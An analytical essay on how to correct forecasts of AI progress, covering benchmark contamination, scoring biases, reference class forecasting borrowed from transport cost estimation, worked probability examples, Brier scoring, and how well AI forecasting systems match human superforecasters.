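Test scores can exaggerate progress. Sarma and colleagues report that AI often reaches the top of leading tests within two years of their release, and that researchers have found test questions in models' training data. Companies also tune their models to famous tests. A score can therefore beat a forecast even when the underlying ability has improved less than the score suggests. Epoch AI adds that tests such as RE-Bench use clean tasks with quick feedback, unlike most research.

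The objection that leaked answers or company tuning inflated the scores is strong for the 2022 tournament's forecasts, three of which were about test scores. It doesn't apply to open problems in mathematics, because nobody could have leaked the answers. It also doesn't apply to revenue, although revenue shows that customers pay for AI, not how much the tools help them. Tuning doesn't always push scores above forecasts either. Many companies optimise for SWE-bench Verified, and its score still came in below the forecast.

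Eighteen months is also a short period. All the forecasts Todd scored covered the same burst of progress, so their misses share a cause and amount to far fewer independent tests than they seem. If progress had returned to its earlier pace in 2025, the same forecasters might have looked about right. In 2016, someone who had followed self-driving cars for 18 months could also have concluded that the cautious forecasters had underestimated progress.

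Scoring forecasts before their deadlines biases the results toward finding them too slow. If a forecast says AI will score 32 percent on a benchmark by the end of 2026, it proves too slow as soon as a model scores higher, but it can't prove too fast until the deadline. Suppose ten forecasts look two years ahead, and five will prove too slow and five too fast. After one year, a scorer may have found three of the slow ones but can't have found any of the fast ones.

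Several of Todd's examples, including revenue and the time horizon, are forecasts for the end of 2026 that were already exceeded by October. Forecasts whose deadlines have passed give a fairer picture. In Epoch AI's survey for 2025, the forecasts for five test scores were a mix of too low, too high and nearly exact. The forecasts for revenue and the olympiad still underestimated progress by a wide margin, so forecasts probably do tend to be too slow, but by less than Todd's list suggests.

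The scorers also had an interest in the result. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and a finding that almost everyone underestimated AI supports that argument. He also graded his own forecasts and chose which others to include. But he published his failures, including the 7 percent, and his findings agree with the Forecasting Research Institute's, which came from a tournament with questions fixed in advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own scenario, and they marked it as running late.

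## Computing a corrected timeline

A corrected timeline replaces the forecaster's date with a range of dates based on how similar past forecasts turned out. Transport planners have corrected cost estimates this way for more than twenty years, and their record shows what the method can and can't fix.

### Reference class forecasting

The method, reference class forecasting, puts the outside view into practice. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes Bent Flyvbjerg's version. The planner finds a class of similar finished projects, works out how far each overran its estimate, and places the new project within that spread, without trying to predict which particular things will go wrong.

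Flyvbjerg used 172 finished road projects. Half of them overran their cost estimates by no more than 15 percent, and four-fifths by no more than 32 percent. A road estimated at £100 million therefore gets a budget of £115 million if the government accepts an even chance of exceeding it, or £132 million if it accepts only one chance in five. For railways, these additions, called uplifts, are 40 and 57 percent.

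The first recorded use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Using Flyvbjerg's uplifts, Arup calculated that the project needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for a four-in-five chance. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) put the eventual overrun on the whole tram project at 52 percent after inflation. This fell between the two uplifts Arup had used, which is encouraging, though it is only one project.

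*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports a larger test, which compared 39 British and 68 American transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003, and the United States did not. Britain set budgets that it expected half its projects to meet, and 62 percent did. The United States set budgets that it expected 70 percent to meet, and 53 percent did. British overruns averaged 5 percent, against 38 percent in a study of 50 British projects from before the rule.

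The drop from 38 to 5 percent probably overstates how well the method works. The earlier 50 projects were public works of several kinds, while 35 of the later 39 were roads, which overrun less than railways or bridges. The comparison with the United States is fairer, but among roads alone a gap that size would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, which were often the worst.

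Even with the uplifts, individual British projects ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, a wider spread than among the American ones. The method seems to have removed most of the bias but little of the random error. Corrected AI forecasts should likewise be right on average, but any one of them could still miss by a lot.

Park's result concerns only costs, because Britain's transport department applies reference class forecasting only to costs. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compares the method with the usual forecasting methods on real projects and finds it the most accurate for both cost and time. However, *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* examines one large public project, the Signalling Programme, and concludes that the outside view was inaccurate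 there.

Flyvbjerg expected the method to do little where planners understate costs on purpose, since they don't want an accurate figure. Daniel Kahneman disagreed and told Park that it should also work on deliberate bias if an independent body does the checking. The British results fit Kahneman's view better. Someone correcting a company's forecast plays the same role as the independent body, so the company's motives matter less than its record.

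### A laboratory head says twelve months

Suppose the head of an AI laboratory says that within 12 months an AI system will complete software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. Restated as a forecast about the capability stage, the claim is that within 12 months some model will reach an 80 percent time horizon of 24 hours, as METR measures it.

The reference class should first match the forecast's stage, because forecasts of capability, deployment and adoption have different track records. It should also match the kind of forecaster and work. *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, 2021) reports interviews with 76 project managers about what makes past projects similar enough to use, which shows how much the choice depends on judgment. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend at least 20 to 30 past cases. Few classes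 of AI forecast have that many yet, so the probabilities below are rough.

The closest class here is AI company leaders, whose "six months" Todd found to mean six to 18, a slip ratio of one to three. That is a rule of thumb, with no stated level of confidence. If it is read as an 80 percent interval, one forecast in ten comes true on time or early and one in ten takes more than three times as long. A lognormal distribution that fits this has a median of √(1 × 3), or about 1.7. Its spread is ln 3 ÷ 2.56, or about 0.43, because the middle 80 percent of a bell curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide. The chance that the event has happened by month t is then:

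chance = Φ((ln(t ÷ 12) − ln 1.73) ÷ 0.43)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. At 24 months, x is (0.693 − 0.549) ÷ 0.43, or 0.33, and Φ(0.33) is 63 percent. The same formula gives 10 percent by 12 months and 90 percent by 36 months.

These figures assume that the range of one to three covers the middle 80 percent of cases. If it covers only the middle half, the chances become 25, 57 and 75 percent. The 24-month figure changes little, but the chance of arrival on time more than doubles.

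### Adding a slower class

The leaders' record comes from a short period of fast progress, and this forecast could turn out to be one of the hard ones. A slower class allows for that. In an illustrative class with a median slip ratio of 4 and a spread of 1, where one event in five never happens, the chance by 24 months is 0.8 × Φ(ln 2 − ln 4), or about 20 percent. The factor of 0.8 accounts for the events that never happen. Without it, the chance would approach 100 percent over time, and the correction would rest on the assumption that the technology is inevitable.

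A reader who gives the leaders' class a weight of 70 percent and the slower class 30 gets:

0.7 × 63 + 0.3 × 20 = 50 percent by 24 months

Equal weights give about 41 percent.

Real cases can replace the invented ones. Nine of the fourteen self-driving forecasts are still open, so they give only lower bounds. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and they usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each open case until it was last observed and then drops it. By this method, 14 percent of the self-driving forecasts had come true by a ratio of 1 and 36 percent by a ratio of 2. The estimate stays at 36 percent for higher ratios because no forecast in the table came true after a ratio of 1.8.

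| Class or mixture | By 12 months | By 24 months | By 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 10% | 63% | 90% |
| Illustrative slower class | 7% | 20% | 31% |
| Leaders 70, slower class 30 | 9% | 50% | 72% |
| Leaders 50, slower class 50 | 8% | 41% | 60% |
| Self-driving forecasts | 14% | 36% | 36% |
| Leaders 70, self-driving 30 | 11% | 55% | 74% |
| Leaders 50, self-driving 50 | 12% | 49% | 63% |

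The 24-month figure is slightly higher with the real class than with the invented one. But only two of the fourteen self-driving forecasts were about capability. Both were made by Elon Musk and are still open. The class is therefore a poor match for stage, and it has too few cases to divide.

### Trends and outside forecasters

The 50 percent figure doesn't yet use any information about the technology itself, which a trend can supply. Suppose the best model now has an 80 percent horizon of three hours. Reaching 24 hours takes three doublings, or about 21 months at the past pace of about seven months each. The pace could change. If the doubling time has an 80 percent chance of being between five and ten months, the chance of three doublings within 24 months is about 68 percent.

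Suppose also that a group of independent forecasters puts the chance at 40 percent. The average of 50, 68 and 40 is about 53 percent. These estimates provide less information than three separate ones would, because the laboratory head has probably looked at the same trend and the forecasters may have read the interview. A reader should publish the range as well as the average, giving the chance as about 50 percent and noting that reasonable methods produce anything from 40 to 70.

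Averaging a few forecasters with good records can work better than averaging a larger crowd. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament that the forecasting website Metaculus ran for AI forecasting programs in summer 2026. The ten best programs as a team almost matched a team of professionals, while a team of all 274 did much worse.

Outside forecasters' estimates also need correcting for their track record. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. A reader could reasonably treat this group's 40 percent as somewhat low.

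The published forecast should give the chance at several dates, the resolution criteria, the classes and weights, and any condition such as "if no government stops the work". Sarma and colleagues suggest also asking how the chances would change under different policies, because a bare 20 percent doesn't help people see how their own choices would affect the outcome.

Publishing several dates also lets people with different risks use the same forecast. Using the leaders' class alone, a company that will lose money if the system is late, and accepts a one-in-five chance of that, should plan for about 30 months. A security team that must be ready before the system arrives, and accepts a one-in-five chance of not being ready, should prepare within about 14 months.

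### The same announcement about adoption

Now suppose the laboratory head says that most large law firms will be using the system within 12 months. The leaders' record is less relevant here, because law firms have to buy the system, check its work and change how they charge. It seems right to reverse the weights, giving 30 percent to the leaders' class and 70 percent to the slower one. The chance that most large law firms will be using the system is then about 33 percent within 24 months and 49 percent within 36.

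Seven of the self-driving forecasts concerned large fleets, Level 4 cars on general sale, or service to half the country, and none has come true. Seven forecasts are too few to conclude that the chance is zero. Laplace's rule of succession adds one success and one failure to the count, which gives 1 ÷ 9, or about 11 percent. Using this figure in place of the slower class lowers the chance of adoption within 24 months to about 27 percent.

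Comparing the chance of adoption with the chance of capability is a quick way to catch many mistakes at this point. Law firms can't widely use a system that doesn't exist, so the chance of adoption has to be lower at every date. Here, adoption has a 33 percent chance and capability has a 50 percent chance, so the forecast passes.

### How corrections go wrong

A reader can mistakenly discount a forecast that somebody has already discounted. If a newspaper reports that the laboratory expects 12 months and its own analysts expect 24, multiplying the analysts' figure by 1.7 gives almost three and a half years. The 1.7 is based on company leaders' past forecasts, and other forecasters have different records. Applying it to the superforecasters' 2035 date for an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad would have moved the date to the mid-2040s, but the event came in 2025. A sign of this mistake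 is that events keep arriving before the corrected dates.

Using cars as the only class for software is a similar error. The car class implies that no more than about a third of laboratory announcements will come true within twice the time stated. If nine of the next ten did, the class would almost certainly be wrong, since that result would have less than a one in a thousand chance if it were right. If six of ten did, as the leaders' class predicts, the evidence against the car class would be much weaker, because six or more would come true about 10 percent of the time even if the car class were right. A reader may need several dozen settled forecasts to tell two classes apart.

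A reader can easily count a company's motives twice. A company's gain from naming early dates is a good reason to doubt them, but the leaders' slip ratios already include any effect of that gain. Suppose a reader corrects the 12 months by the leaders' record and then doubles the result because the company is raising money. The chance by 24 months falls from 63 percent to 10 percent. The reader can catch this mistake by writing down the evidence for each adjustment. If two adjustments rest on the same past forecasts, the reader should keep only one.

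Weights are the easiest part to abuse. With the two classes above, changing the weights can give any answer between 20 and 63 percent for 24 months. The example's 70 percent weight puts the answer at almost exactly one half, so an analyst who wanted to say "more likely than not" would only have to choose 75. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn of the same danger in transport, where planners who adjust an uplift without objective evidence can bring the optimism back. A reader should fix the weights before calculating anything and publish the answer for a few other weights, because a conclusion that holds for only one set is weak.

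### Scoring the correction

The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

One reader takes the laboratory head at their word and forecasts a 90 percent chance of the capability by 12 months, 95 percent by 24 and 98 percent by 36. Another uses the corrected 9, 50 and 72 percent. If the capability arrives in month 20, the outcomes at those three dates are 0, 1 and 1. The first reader's squared errors are 0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0004, averaging 0.27. The second reader's are 0.008, 0.25 and 0.078, averaging 0.11.

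| When the capability arrives | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Month 10 | 0.004 | 0.39 |
| Month 20 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Month 30 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| After month 36 | 0.89 | 0.26 |

The correction loses badly if the laboratory is right, so one result can't settle which reader has the better method. On the 12-month question, the corrected forecast wins over many announcements as long as fewer than about half of them come true on time. (The break-even point is halfway between the two probabilities.)

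Complacent forecasters can also score well for years. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2 percent chance each year, which will take 50 years to occur on average. Until it does, people who say 0 percent will have better scores than people who correctly say 2 percent. Someone who always predicts that AI won't reach the next milestone may likewise have a good record until the year it does.

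The reader should therefore decide in advance what would change the correction. In the leaders' class, one announcement in ten should come true on time. At that rate, the chance that three or more of the next ten do so is about 7 percent, so that result would be a reason to look again. The chance of five or more is only about 0.2 percent, so that result would mean the class is out of date. Events can also force a revision before any forecast resolves. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or automates more than half of AI research.

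Some evidence suggests that scoring helps. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate by the end of 2025, once he had corrected how he read the trends. Epoch AI suggests that its survey's forecasts for the Cybench security test were too low because some people hadn't extended the existing trend and many had assumed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a hacking test. Forecasters can fix both errors next time, but only if someone has written down the reasons as well as the numbers.

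### What institutions could do

Disclosing a forecaster's stake in a technology is the easiest remedy, but the evidence that it works is weak. Every news outlet that repeated Intel's $7 trillion estimate named Intel, and the estimate still spread. Disclosure is worth having because it lets a careful reader choose the right reference class, but the reader must then correct the forecast.

Independent checking has better support. The British rule worked partly because the government was paying and could refuse money to projects without an uplift. Flyvbjerg wanted to go further and hold forecasters responsible for their errors, with professional and even criminal penalties for those who consistently mislead. American courts have so far protected most corporate forecasts, so such penalties would need new law. A government that buys AI systems could copy the British rule without new law, by asking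 for a corrected date before it signs a contract that depends on a forecast.

Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and evaluators outside the leading laboratories to supply test results. The o3 episode supports them, since Epoch AI's own test gave well under half the score that OpenAI had announced. Sarma and colleagues also list their employer, RAND, among the organisations that do such work and should get more money for it, so their advice isn't disinterested either.

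Corrections depend on public forecast records, which are needed to calculate slip ratios. The AI Forecast Ledger is an informal record with limited use because it covers only a handful of the loudest forecasts. Forecasters who publish on a schedule and keep old versions provide a better model. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, says in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that it intends to revise its dates regularly and that they had become slightly earlier. It defines its main milestone as a coding system so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Nobody can observe that preference directly, so the forecast will be harder to score than one about a test result.

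Tournaments with cash prizes give forecasters a reason to be accurate rather than exciting. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers $175,000 a year in prizes to people who build AI forecasting programs, and hides its professionals' forecasts from the programs so that they can't copy them. The scores separate good forecasters from poor ones reliably enough to be useful. But the questions in the spring 2026 round all settled within about five months, so the results are weak evidence of who can forecast five years ahead. The prizes are also tiny next to what a company can earn by predicting an early date, so executives have little reason to enter.

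### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems could give anyone access to outside estimates. They are usually ordinary models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides them through research (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test.

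Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed this. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are a large part of their method. Forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A model that mostly repeats market prices adds almost nothing to an average that already includes them.

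The Metaculus tournaments avoid the first problem because professionals answer new questions each season. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the programs by 20 points a question. The gap was 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, far too small to tell apart from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't match the best people, and now works with a company that makes such an agent. Together, the results support rough parity between professionals and programs on questions that settle within months.

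AI systems match human forecasters on ordinary questions, but not on all the questions that matter here. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, such as how a date would change if a government imposed a rule, and that experts still thought them worse at these than top superforecasters. AI systems also underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do, and their instructions may contribute. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own programs includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sound for most subjects, but AI has often departed from the status quo.

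The forecasting systems also depend on models from companies with a stake in the answers. One question in the spring tournament was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by the middle of March, and the best of Metaculus's own programs ran on an OpenAI model. A model may have absorbed its maker's view of the future from its training data, or from the maker's choices about how it should talk about the company. Whether this shifts forecasts is still an open question, but it would be easy to test. Someone could put the same hundred questions about AI companies to models from four of them, and check whether each model gives its own maker more favorable forecasts than the others do. Until then, a reader who wants an AI system's opinion on a laboratory's date should ask at least two systems from competing companies, and treat their answers as little more than one independent opinion.
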